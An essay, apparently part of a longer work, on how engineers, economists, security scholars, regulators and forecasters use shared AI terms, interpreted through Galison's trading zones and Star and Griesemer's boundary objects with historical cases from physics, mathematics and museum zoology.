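# Trading zones and boundary objects: how different disciplines reason together about the future of AI

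## The fields that forecast AI and the words they share

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from several fields. Engineers extrapolate trends in AI performance, economists estimate AI's effects on output and jobs, and security scholars ask how AI may shift power between states. Regulators must decide which companies owe which duties, often before anyone knows how the technology will turn out. Forecasters, some of them paid and many of them hobbyists, assign dates and probabilities to these developments. These groups read one another's work and share many terms, such as "compute", "capability", "agent" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Historians, sociologists and philosophers have studied for decades how groups cooperate when they hold different beliefs or mean different things by the same words.

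A policy briefing might say that "a model trained with 10^25 operations now completes eight-hour tasks". An engineer would read this as a test result and assume that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. An economist would ask which jobs contain such tasks, how the model's cost compares with a wage, and whether any firm has bought it. A security scholar would ask whose model it is, who else could build or steal it, and whether the tasks include breaking into computer networks. A regulator would focus on the number of operations, because the European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold at 10^25, and would then consider the developer's duties.

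None of the four has made a mistake, but if they met, they could talk for some time before noticing that they were discussing four different subjects.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the technical terms have fairly settled meanings. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines an AI model as a program that processes an input to do a job, such as predicting something, classifying the input or generating new material. A system is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window or content filters. The difference matters for the constructed sentence because a model alone does not complete an eight-hour task. Testers wrap it in extra software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and work through many steps, so the score measures the model and scaffold together.

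Training is the process by which a model learns from data. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect, to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. A run of that size is no longer giant, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, ten times as much, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog.

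"Compute" is a looser term than "training compute". Bengio and colleagues use it for all the hardware, software and infrastructure that AI requires, whereas "training compute" means the number of operations used to train one model. A minister who promises more compute therefore usually means data centres, not the number an engineer reports for a model.

A benchmark is a standardised test, usually a fixed set of scored tasks, used to compare systems. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds planning. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the term has no widely accepted definition, and people also disagree about how much agency a system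 needs to count as an agent.

Even specialists define words they use daily in different ways, as two glossaries produced by AI safety experts in the same year show. The Singapore glossary defines "alignment" as the activity of creating or modifying an AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. Bengio and colleagues define it as a property of a model, its propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions.

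Automation means using technology to do a task with less human involvement or none. Economists analyze it task by task because most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine that takes over one may make the others more valuable.

A forecast gives a date or a probability for a future event. Scoring it later requires resolution criteria, the written rules a judge uses to decide whether the event happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a side effect of these rules in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Because nobody can check cleanly whether "AGI" has arrived, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus use a narrower target that a judge can verify. Developers will reach a narrower target sooner, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in expert surveys with broader definitions.

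### What each field predicts, and on what evidence

A prediction that AI will raise growth by so many points combines several predictions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether AI will become able to do a large amount of valuable work, what would then happen to the economy, and which policies would be best. Computer scientists who build benchmarks and researchers who collect predictions about AI capability work on the first question, and economists work on the second. Karger and colleagues argue that policy advice lags because it depends on the answers to both. The three questions leave out threats between states, which is reasonable in a paper about growth, but a security scholar would rank those threats near the top.

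Engineers predict test performance, and their evidence is measurements that others could repeat. The eight hours in the constructed sentence come from one such measurement, called the time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calculates it. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success on the curve is 50%.

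The result is less precise than it sounds. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and estimated that the choice of tasks often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so "eight hours" may mean anything from four to sixteen. Engineers then extend such measurements into the future. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but extending a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It is also unclear how closely any test tracks general ability, since test questions leak into training data and models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years.

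Economists predict quantities that statistical offices publish. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents about GDP growth, the share of adults in the labour force, the wealth held by the richest tenth of households, and total factor productivity, which is growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Even a striking correlation does not settle much for economists, who want to know its cause, and Karger and colleagues give an example. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly related to whether a worker's firm had adopted the technology. The decline is real in both countries, but AI may or may not be the cause.

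When data run out, economists reason from models of how work divides into tasks, and their results vary widely. Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. He thinks AI will struggle wherever success has no clear measure, as in teaching or nursing, and that workers will move into those jobs. Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18% growth a year, treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI will keep climbing. Wages could help to decide between them. Acemoglu's view would gain support if copywriters' pay fell while nurses' pay held up, and Korinek's would if pay gaps across occupations narrowed quickly as AI spread.

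Test scores are only the starting point for this reasoning. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electric power in American factories came two to four decades after adoption, though they doubt that software will take as long. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to distinguish capability from adoption, and to count a capability as achieved only if an AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as a human. A model that fails at half of its eight-hour tasks would not qualify unless people failed about as often.

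Security scholars predict threats and shifts in power, and they usually estimate a threat from what a rival can do and what it intends. They cannot run repeated trials, and rely instead on past crises, intelligence reports and arguments about incentives. One such argument is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety alarm its neighbours, who respond in kind. These methods are harder to apply to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a war expecting to win.

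In this field, a false belief about capability can matter as much as a true one. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even a superintelligent AI could eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent, because countermeasures would defeat the attempt. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of such a strike, which no benchmark measures, could still make states quick to use their nuclear weapons.

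Where the evidence is thin or secret, officials standardise the wording. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) words every judgement in its assessment of AI and cyber threats using a fixed yardstick that ties each phrase to a stated range of likelihood. When it writes that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, "almost certainly" refers to one of those ranges. Defence planners also treat low probabilities differently from most forecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that planners prepare for a contingency without waiting for agreement on how likely it is, provided that it is plausible and would do great harm.

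Regulators set quantities more than they predict them. A legal duty needs a trigger that inspectors can check and companies can anticipate. In a footnote, Sarma and colleagues explain that training compute appeals to regulators because it is comparatively easy to observe and administer. They also call it crude, since the same amount of compute can yield different capabilities and developers can find ways to avoid a threshold. (The same footnote expands the unit as operations "per second", which is a speed (FLOPS) rather than a total (FLOP), an easy mistake.) Any such trigger rests on an implicit forecast. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave the public exposed.

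Legal wording can also reverse a term's meaning. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They warn that the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A scientist and a lawyer who both worry about systemic risk from AI may therefore mean different things by it.

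Generalist forecasters rely on their track records. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus users with strong calibration on the questions that have resolved. Most of those questions were short-term and well specified, so this evidence is of limited use for forecasts of AGI, where nobody has a track record.

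### Do the shared words join the fields?

Some disagreements between these fields may not be real. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, since the researcher is predicting when the first system with a certain ability will appear, and the economist when society will change. This confusion has practical consequences. In exercises that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would have.

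Other disagreements would remain even if the fields defined their terms the same way. One is about how economies work. Economists expect production bottlenecks, or "weak links", to hold back growth however well AI performs elsewhere. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives this as the main reason economists' forecasts are so far below those of AI researchers and chief executives.

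Agreement is harder to examine than disagreement, because people rarely question a word that everyone accepts. The shared words may connect what these fields know, or they may only make the fields seem to agree. Scholars developed the main theories about this by studying other subjects, such as physics and museum work, and few have applied them to AI forecasts.

The historian Peter Galison argues that groups can trade results much as neighbouring peoples trade goods, coordinating locally without agreeing on what the exchanged things mean. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer argue that groups can cooperate through shared objects that each uses in its own way, so long as people also standardise their methods. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) applies this idea to the "sandboxes" in which companies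 test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. For the sociologist Harry Collins, cooperation depends on people learning to speak the other field's language. *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026) contains a modest version of this advice for AI teams, which is to ask early what each discipline means even by a word like "tool".

The philosopher David Chalmers's work on disputes that are wholly about the meaning of a word gives grounds for a gloomier view, that a shared vocabulary hides what people disagree about. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) introduces the name "counterfeit boundary objects" for terms that each side wrongly believes the other understands in the same way. Alternatively, the balance of power may matter more than the meanings, in which case whoever funds the work or writes the statute chooses the words and everyone else adopts them.

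## Trading zones: cooperating without agreeing

The concept of a trading zone addresses a problem that the historian Thomas Kuhn raised in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared set of beliefs, methods and model solutions, and that a scientific revolution replaces one paradigm with another. Scientists often keep the old words but use them with new meanings. In Newton's physics, for example, total mass never changes, whereas in Einstein's, mass can turn into energy. Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral language into which both can be translated without loss and then compared point by point.

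The logical positivists, an earlier school, had hoped that plain reports of observation would supply this neutral language. Kuhn and his allies replied that theory shapes observation itself. In *Trading Zone*, an essay from his book *Image and Logic* (1997), Galison accepts this reply but rejects the picture of science that came with it, in which theory and experiment change abruptly at the same moment and nothing carries over from one period to the next.

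### Three subcultures of physics

Galison divides twentieth-century physicists into theorists, experimenters and instrument builders. Each group had its own journals, meetings and standards of proof, and each changed at its own pace. Quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, while experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison compares this to brickwork, where the joints in one row don't line up with those in the next. Physics could survive a break in theory because experiments and instruments continued across it.

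This argument created a new difficulty, because Kuhn had identified a paradigm by a community's agreement on what exists, how to find out about it and which laws it obeys, and by its separate journals and conferences. By those criteria, the theorists and experimenters of a single year already belonged to different paradigms. Galison had started with a gulf between physicists before and after a revolution, and now he also had one between colleagues in the same building. Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, recalls that he had wanted his picture of physics to have the strength of a New England stone wall, but had ended up with plywood whose layers were coming apart.

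Yet physicists could compare their results. In the first decade of the twentieth century, four theorists held incompatible views of the electron's mass. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz thought that it came wholly from the electron's own electromagnetic field, but Abraham pictured a rigid sphere and Lorentz one that flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop the flattened electron from flying apart. Albert Einstein ignored the electron's structure and reasoned from clocks and rulers. The experimenters Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer used electric and magnetic fields to deflect fast electrons and measure their mass. All four theorists accepted that these measurements bore on their theories, even though they continued to disagree about what mass was. When results went against him, Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann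 had done the experiment well, but he calculated predictions for it and designed a version of his own.

### From jargon to creole

By the 1980s, historians described scientific practice as local, varying from one laboratory to the next. But they still compared a theory to an entire language, such as French or German, that could only be translated as a whole. Galison found a better comparison in the work of linguists who study border regions, above all Tom Dutton's history of Police Motu. The Motu, a people of what is now Papua New Guinea, spoke a simplified version of their language with the outsiders who traded them game for pots and sea products. Under British rule, the colonial police, many of whom were not native speakers, adopted this version and expanded it for their work. Prisoners, often men of high standing, then brought it home to their villages. In time, people used it in radio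 programmes and everyday life.

A pidgin is a contact language with a reduced vocabulary and grammar that nobody speaks as a mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Galison also uses "jargon" for something smaller than a pidgin, a handful of terms that two groups share. He counts diagrams, computer code and rules for handling equipment as language. His example of a scientific creole is biochemistry, in which students can now train from the start. Many pidgins never become creoles. Some that Koreans and Americans used in the early 1950s vanished when the fighting ended. "Neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists had hoped to establish after 1945, also more or less vanished.

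Traders need to agree only on the exchange, so two people can swap a crystal for a flute without agreeing on what either object is for. Galison calls this limited shared understanding a thin description, in contrast to a thick description, which would include everything the object means to its owner. He takes an example from the anthropologist Michael Taussig, who studied peasants in a Colombian valley. Some of them hid a peso note in one hand while a priest baptised a child, believing that the note received the baptism and would later return to its owner, bringing other notes with it. The landowner who sold them eggs saw money as neutral capital, but the sale still went through.

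Scientists can share a procedure in the same way. To synchronise two distant clocks, a person at one clock, A, times a signal's round trip to a person at the other, B. If the round trip takes two millionths of a second and A sends another signal at noon, B sets the clock to one millionth of a second past noon when it arrives. Poincaré used this rule in his physics, in his philosophical writing on what "simultaneous" means, and in his work for the Paris Bureau of Longitude, whose surveyors sent time signals by telegraph to make maps. Galison sees the rule as belonging equally to all three fields, as Times Square belongs to each of the streets that cross there.

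### Radar and the physics of the electron

In late 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up the Radiation Laboratory to develop radar that used a British device for generating microwaves. The first team shared one room and worked on a different component of the radar set in each corner. An engineer who had recorded sound for the film company Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer sat beside physicists.

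Neither profession could solve the problem with its existing tools. Radio engineers treated a circuit as a set of simple parts, which works when the waves are much longer than the parts. Microwaves are about as long as the parts, so their energy radiates away, and the laboratory had to guide them through hollow metal pipes. Physicists could in principle calculate the fields inside any pipe from Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, but at a real junction between pipes the calculation was too complicated to carry out.

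The theorist Julian Schwinger made progress by adopting a habit of the engineers. To analyze something complicated, such as a loudspeaker, engineers ignored what happened inside it and replaced it on paper with an "equivalent circuit", an arrangement of simple parts that would give the same output for the same input. Schwinger's group used Maxwell's equations to work out equivalent circuits for the pipes and junctions, which engineers could then combine using their usual algebra. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, describes the result as a pidgin that took its words from the physicists and its grammar, the rules for combining things, from the engineers. By the end of the war it had become its own field, microwave physics, and students soon trained in it directly.

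The exchange also changed the physics Schwinger returned to. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, gave infinite answers whenever physicists went beyond a first approximation, because the sums included processes at arbitrarily high energies that no experiment could reach. Schwinger treated these processes as he had treated the inside of a junction. He gathered their unknown effects into a few quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge, took the values of those quantities from experiment, and calculated the rest. This technique, renormalisation, gave finite and very precise predictions.

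Galison supports the connection by citing Schwinger's later statement that his work on microwave pipes had led him to this viewpoint. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar in Japan and independently developed a similar theory, also said that the wartime work had mattered. But radar cannot have been the only route, because Richard Feynman, who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize with both men, reached an equivalent theory after spending the war working on the atomic bomb.

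### One theory in two textbooks

In the early 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write a textbook on quantum field theory and ended up with two. They wrote the first, *Relativistic Quantum Mechanics* (1964), for experimenters as well as students, and the second, *Relativistic Quantum Fields* (1965), for fellow theorists.

Readers of the 1964 book learn to calculate with Feynman diagrams, which are drawings of particles meeting and parting. To find how likely an event is, they draw its diagrams, turn each part into a mathematical factor by rule, multiply the factors and integrate. An internal line for a spinless particle of mass μ and momentum q, for example, becomes i/(q² − μ² + iε), where ε is a very small positive number. The book justifies these rules with plausible arguments, and the 1965 volume proves them. Readers of the first book also have to accept that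 electrons obey the exclusion principle, which forbids two of them from sharing the same state, because its derivation comes in the second.

Even the central symbol, ψ, means different things in the two books. In the 1964 book it describes the state of a single particle, while in the 1965 book it is an operator that can create or destroy particles at any point in space and time. A physicist who knew only the first book would disagree with one who thought in terms of the second about what the theory describes, but both would calculate the same probability for a photon bouncing off an electron.

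Galison calls the way a group talks to outsiders "out-talk" and the way its members talk among themselves "in-talk". Out-talk can be hard. Some calculations in Bjorken and Drell's 1964 book, an example of out-talk, are more elaborate than the proofs in its sequel. Bjorken and Drell also suggested that Feynman diagrams might outlast the field theory behind them.

Galison treats the 1964 book as an attempt to create a stable pidgin. The book is a weaker example than radar, because theorists wrote all of it, whereas engineers and physicists built the language of microwave circuits together. It is closer to Motu at the stage when the Motu alone decided how to simplify their language. Experimenters also had their own out-talk, leaving out the details that connected one laboratory procedure to another when they addressed theorists.

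### A dispute over one number

Algebraic geometers study shapes defined by polynomial equations. One such shape, the quintic threefold, is the set of solutions to an equation of degree five in five variables, such as x₀⁵ + x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ = 0. Mathematicians wanted to know how many curves of each degree lie inside a typical quintic threefold.

A rough calculation, set as an exercise in *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024), suggests that the number is finite. The five coordinates of a rational curve of degree d are polynomials of degree d in the same two variables, with 5(d + 1) coefficients in total. Four of these choices don't affect the curve, since one only rescales the coordinates and three only relabel its points, which leaves 5d + 1. Substituting the curve into the quintic equation gives a polynomial of degree 5d, which has 5d + 1 coefficients, and the curve lies inside the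 shape only if all of them are zero. There are as many conditions as free choices, so one expects a finite number of solutions, as with two equations in two unknowns.

By 1986 mathematicians had counted 2,875 curves of degree one and 609,250 of degree two. Two Norwegians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, wrote a computer program to count the curves of degree three.

The physicists Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes came to the same question from string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and needs extra dimensions, possibly in the shape of a quintic threefold. What mathematicians call the number of rational curves of degree d is, as *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) explains, an "instanton number" to physicists, part of a quantum correction. The correction is hard to calculate directly. But string theorists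 had found that two different spaces can give the same physics, and on the second, or mirror, space the same quantity needs only classical geometry. The physicists could therefore obtain every count at once from a single series, in which n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of curves and the powers of q keep track of the degree:

5 + n₁q/(1 − q) + 2³n₂q²/(1 − q²) + 3³n₃q³/(1 − q³) + …

Their calculation on the mirror space gives 8,564,575,000 as the coefficient of q³. The n₁ term accounts for 2,875 of this and the n₂ term for none. Dividing the rest by 27 gives n₃ = 317,206,375. The Norwegians' program gave 2,682,549,425, about eight and a half times as large.

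Galison dates this clash to 1990, but *Forgotten Motives* (2014) places it at a meeting in Berkeley in 1991. Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their code, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number.

Each side found the other's methods almost incomprehensible, so a single number was all they had in common. That was enough, because both had specified the same equation and the same degree, and neither could dismiss a disagreement between two whole numbers as a difference in meaning. Nobody had yet proved that the instanton number counts curves, but the physicists' method also gave the known values for degrees one and two. A mismatch at degree three therefore meant that either someone had miscalculated or the two quantities were different. When the corrected program produced the physicists' nine-digit number, coincidence was no longer a plausible explanation.

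Both groups also had reasons to continue. The mathematicians had seen an easy route to results that had taken them decades, and the physicists offered counts up to degree ten within hours. The physicists wanted to understand the strange spaces their theory required. Neither group outranked the other, and no government had ordered them to cooperate, as one had at the Radiation Laboratory during the war.

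Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. The 1992 guide *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, written for mathematicians, already lists the physicists' calculation as mathematically significant evidence. In *Rational curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds*, a mathematician checks further predictions from the physics. Alexander Givental proved the original statement about curve counts in 1996.

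The understanding has not spread evenly. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a proof, co-written by the Fields medallist Maxim Kontsevich, that applies ideas from string theory to the classification of polynomials. Algebraic geometers could not yet follow it, though some trusted Kontsevich's reputation, and mathematics departments around the world started reading groups. More than thirty years after the first exchange, a creole existed between the two fields, but most algebraic geometers did not speak it.

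### Objections to the theory

Galison argues that scientific subcultures can be distinct enough to trade without being pure. A subculture only has to change slowly compared with what stays the same, just as a university that began as a seminary can still be the same university. He looks for practices that "travel in packs", so that people who use one of a group's methods tend to share its other methods, its values and its idea of a proof. He says the concept of a subculture does not apply where practices do not cluster like this. For example, sorting Lord Kelvin, who worked on atoms, smoke rings and the theory of knots, into the theorists or the experimenters would be a distortion. Similarly, in AI forecasting, an economist who also builds models and enters forecasting tournaments may not belong to any one camp.

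Another objection is that "trade" brings in the assumptions of a market, such as money, profit and calculated self-interest. Galison answers with anthropology. People also exchange gifts, barter, and pass goods around in circles where repayment comes much later and from someone else. One peasant community in Panama found the idea of selling for a profit almost incomprehensible. All that Galison needs is that an object can mean one thing to the giver and another to the receiver. (He also denies that trade requires equals, since the radio engineers changed the thinking of physicists who outranked them.)

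The linguistic comparison has met more resistance. In the symposium where Galison outlined his book, the historian Jeff Hughes called the metaphor of pidgins and creoles "overstretched". The philosopher of science Alan Chalmers observed there that communities can trade without any common aim, whereas particle physicists believe they are contributing to one enterprise. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, count pidgins and creoles as only one of many ways to communicate across a language gap.

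The anthropological analogy also faces a dilemma. Trading peoples who share a history, tools and customs may not differ very deeply, but those who share none of these are a poor model for scientists, who have usually passed through similar universities. The dilemma applies to Galison's own cases. The physicists and radio engineers at the Radiation Laboratory all knew calculus and wanted to win the same war, and the string theorists and geometers all knew what a curve of degree three was.

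This criticism weakens Galison's explanation more than his description. His cases are good evidence that people can coordinate on results while disagreeing about what the results mean, but weaker evidence that a reduced contact language made this possible, because shared training might explain much of the coordination. The two explanations lead to different expectations about cooperation on AI. If training matters most, engineers and economists, who both learn statistics, should cooperate more easily than engineers and lawyers. If the contact language matters most, any two of these fields could cooperate once they had a procedure to share.

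### Signs of a working pidgin in AI forecasting

Galison does not discuss AI, so any test for a trading zone in AI forecasting has to be inferred from his cases. The most convincing sign would be an error that one field corrected because of another field's result, as happened with the count of curves. This can happen only when both fields would notice if their results conflicted. The AGI forecast and the labour forecast that Sarma and colleagues imagined cannot correct each other, because both could come true.

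Suppose instead that an engineer, relying on test scores, expects an AI system to process 80% of a company's invoices without human correction, and an economist finds from the company's records that the figure is 30%. They cannot both be right about the same invoices. The test may have used unusually tidy invoices, in which case the engineer would learn that the test was a poor guide to the company's work. Or the clerks may have "corrected" entries that were already right, in which case the economist would learn that the records overstate how often the system needs correction.

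Most forecasts are harder to correct than the curve count. Ellingsrud and Strømme could check their program and run it again, but nobody can check a forecast about 2040 until 2040. Trading zones should therefore form more easily around present measurements and short-term questions than around distant dates. Imprecise measurements also make disagreements harder to see. METR's time horizons are uncertain by a factor of two, so they could reveal a disagreement as large as the one over the curves, but not one of 30%.

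Shared calculations are another sign of a trading zone. Schwinger's equivalent circuits were useful because engineers could put them into their own algebra and get an answer. An economist who quotes a trend in AI performance in a paper's introduction, then runs a growth model that doesn't include it, is using the trend only as a talking point. One can check whether a borrowed figure is part of the calculation by changing it and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

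Joint procedures also count if members of both fields can tell when someone has followed them wrongly. The rule for synchronising clocks meets this condition. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to count a capability only at the cost and reliability of a human, and that rule nearly meets it. It resembles Bjorken and Drell's first volume more than the radar pidgin, because the researchers wrote it for everyone.

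A slogan can look similar because several fields use it, organisations hold conferences about it, and officials put it in joint statements. But no calculation depends on it, and when two results conflict, each side can say it meant something else. Galison is similarly impatient with labels such as "interdisciplinary", which he compares to the claim by Molière's quack doctor that opium causes sleep because of its sleep-inducing power.

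Researchers can also look for trading zones in citations. Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, linked about 215,000 papers on complex systems by their shared references. Disciplines connected through small communities formed around a tool, such as the DNA microchip, or a concept, such as the network. One such community, which analysed DNA chip data, produced only 2.3% of the papers on neural networks but accounted for 46.3% of the connections between that field and biology. The same method would work on papers about the future of AI. If a shared word were helping economists and engineers work together, a small group of papers with a common method should account for a large share of the links between the two fields. Citations alone would not show this, since people also cite work they do not use.

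Regulators may be able to trade without any shared calculation. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's study of disputes over water in Florida and California. In Florida, federal and state regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers argued bitterly in some of their early meetings about the Everglades. They later negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water without giving up their own values. By analogy, a government and an AI company might agree on what the company must report after an accident while disagreeing about whether AGI is near. Galison admits that nobody yet understands why some such negotiations succeed and others fail.

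Even a pidgin that works leaves a great deal out. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (Kennefick, 2018) gives an example from astronomy. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a collapsed star that emits regular radio pulses, that orbits another star in just under eight hours. Relativity implies that such a pair loses energy as gravitational waves, and a formula Einstein published in 1918 gives the rate. In 1978 Taylor announced that the orbit was shrinking as the formula predicted. Someone in the audience asked which prediction he meant. Taylor had not known that relativists were still arguing over whether the formula applied to such stars, and the chairman had to whisper the name of a textbook to him.

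The astronomers and theorists did develop a shared set of equations with adjustable parameters, in which each theory of gravity corresponded to particular parameter values. Kennefick treats these equations as a pidgin in Galison's sense. They let astronomers compare rival theories' predictions with their data, but not judge whether the theorists had derived those predictions correctly. Economists who adopt a measure of AI progress could be in Taylor's position, using the number correctly without knowing that the engineers who produce it disagree about what it measures.

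## Boundary objects: shared things that each group uses in its own way

Many people who cooperate seldom meet and have less in common than Galison's physicists and engineers, who shared a building and a good deal of mathematics. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied one such case, the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. The people who built its collection included a theorist of evolution, a rich amateur naturalist, hobby collectors, fur trappers and a university president. Most of them had no interest in the theory the collection was supposed to support.

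### What each group wanted from the museum

Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. She saw California's wildlife disappearing as settlement spread and wanted a careful record of it. She contributed more than 20,000 specimens, paid for the building and the salaries, approved spending in minute detail, and hired and fired the staff.

Joseph Grinnell, whom she chose as director, wanted to develop a theory of how the environment itself evolved and so drove natural selection. Darwin had said little about the environmental forces that make species change. For his theory, Grinnell needed to know which animals lived together in a given place, at what time of day and year, and how that changed over decades. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat", and an animal that arrived without this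 information was nearly useless to Grinnell.

The amateur collectors enjoyed camping and outwitting animals, and hoped that scientific work would strengthen their campaigns for conservation. Trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that they "can't see anything in a skin except its commercial value" and that they kept breaking the skulls. The university wanted prestige, and accepted the museum as long as Alexander paid for it. She was annoyed when the university's president praised her work in terms of what it had cost, and Grinnell had to remind her that money was "the common standard".

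### Rules for collecting

Grinnell dealt with part of the problem by writing rules, which covered even punctuation. In a handout, he told his students to number everything from an expedition in a single series, whether it was a nest, an egg or an animal killed on the road, and to give the exact place of capture, including the altitude and county. The contents of an animal's cheek pouches went into small labelled envelopes, inside a stout box to protect them from being crushed. Students had to write full notes, including details that seemed worthless, because nobody could foresee what later researchers would need.

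The rules told people how to collect specimens but not why, so a collector could follow them without knowing any ecology, and people who disagreed about evolution had no reason to discuss it. Star and Griesemer stress how delicate the balance was. The rules had to be strict enough for the specimens to be useful in research, but not so strict that amateurs who were already camping in the wilderness and bargaining with farmers would stop helping.

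The museum's biologists turned the notes into lists of the species at each place, and used the lists to map where groups of species lived. They then laid these maps over maps of environmental features such as temperature and rainfall. They took the features whose boundaries best matched the animals' as the most likely explanations of why a species lived in one area and not the next. An amateur's careless note about altitude could therefore shift a boundary on a theorist's map. The collectors' work was part of the calculation, as Schwinger's equivalent circuits were for radio engineers, although only the biologists could carry out the last steps.

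Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the participants did not have to agree about theory. Most of them shared the aim of preserving a record of California's wildlife, and the others took part for money. The study also did not compare the museum with one that had similar funding but looser rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the museum's success Alexander's fortune would have bought without the strict rules. Star and Griesemer call their discussion "suggestive rather than conclusive".

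### Four kinds of boundary object

Star and Griesemer argue that the groups needed shared things to work on as well as shared rules. They call these things boundary objects. Boundary objects are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but stable enough for everyone to recognise them as the same thing. The shared version specifies very little, and each group fills in the rest when it uses the object for its own work. The object may be physical, like a preserved bird, or abstract, like the idea of a species. Grinnell designed his rules, but the boundary objects emerged as people worked together, without any one person designing them.

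One of the four kinds of boundary object that Star and Griesemer found at the museum is the repository, an ordered pile of things with a standard index, such as a library or the museum's own collection. It helps groups that study things in different units. A taxonomist could take out a single skull, and an ecologist every record from one valley, without having to explain their purposes to each other.

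An ideal type is a description that fits no single case exactly, such as a diagram or an atlas. Their museum example is the species. No chipmunk matches the description of its species in every detail, but collectors and theorists could both use the species name to identify an animal. Some vagueness helps, because a description that fitted one animal perfectly would not fit the next.

Coincident boundaries are objects that share an outline but differ in their contents. Amateurs and biologists both drew maps of California with the same state border. The amateurs' maps resembled road maps and marked campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps were shaded to show "life zones", an ecological classification of habitats. One member of the museum's staff described its policy as turning back on reaching Nevada. The state border suited nearly everyone. It gave Grinnell a natural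 laboratory of manageable size, gave conservationists a cause, and let the university say that it was serving the people of the state.

A standardised form is a fixed set of blanks, like the one that collectors filled in for each animal. It removes differences in how camps record animals, so a record made in the mountains means the same thing in Berkeley. Star and Griesemer do not claim that the four kinds are a complete list, and the kinds overlap in practice. For example, a drawer of labelled birds belongs to a repository but depends on forms and species names.

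### One route or many

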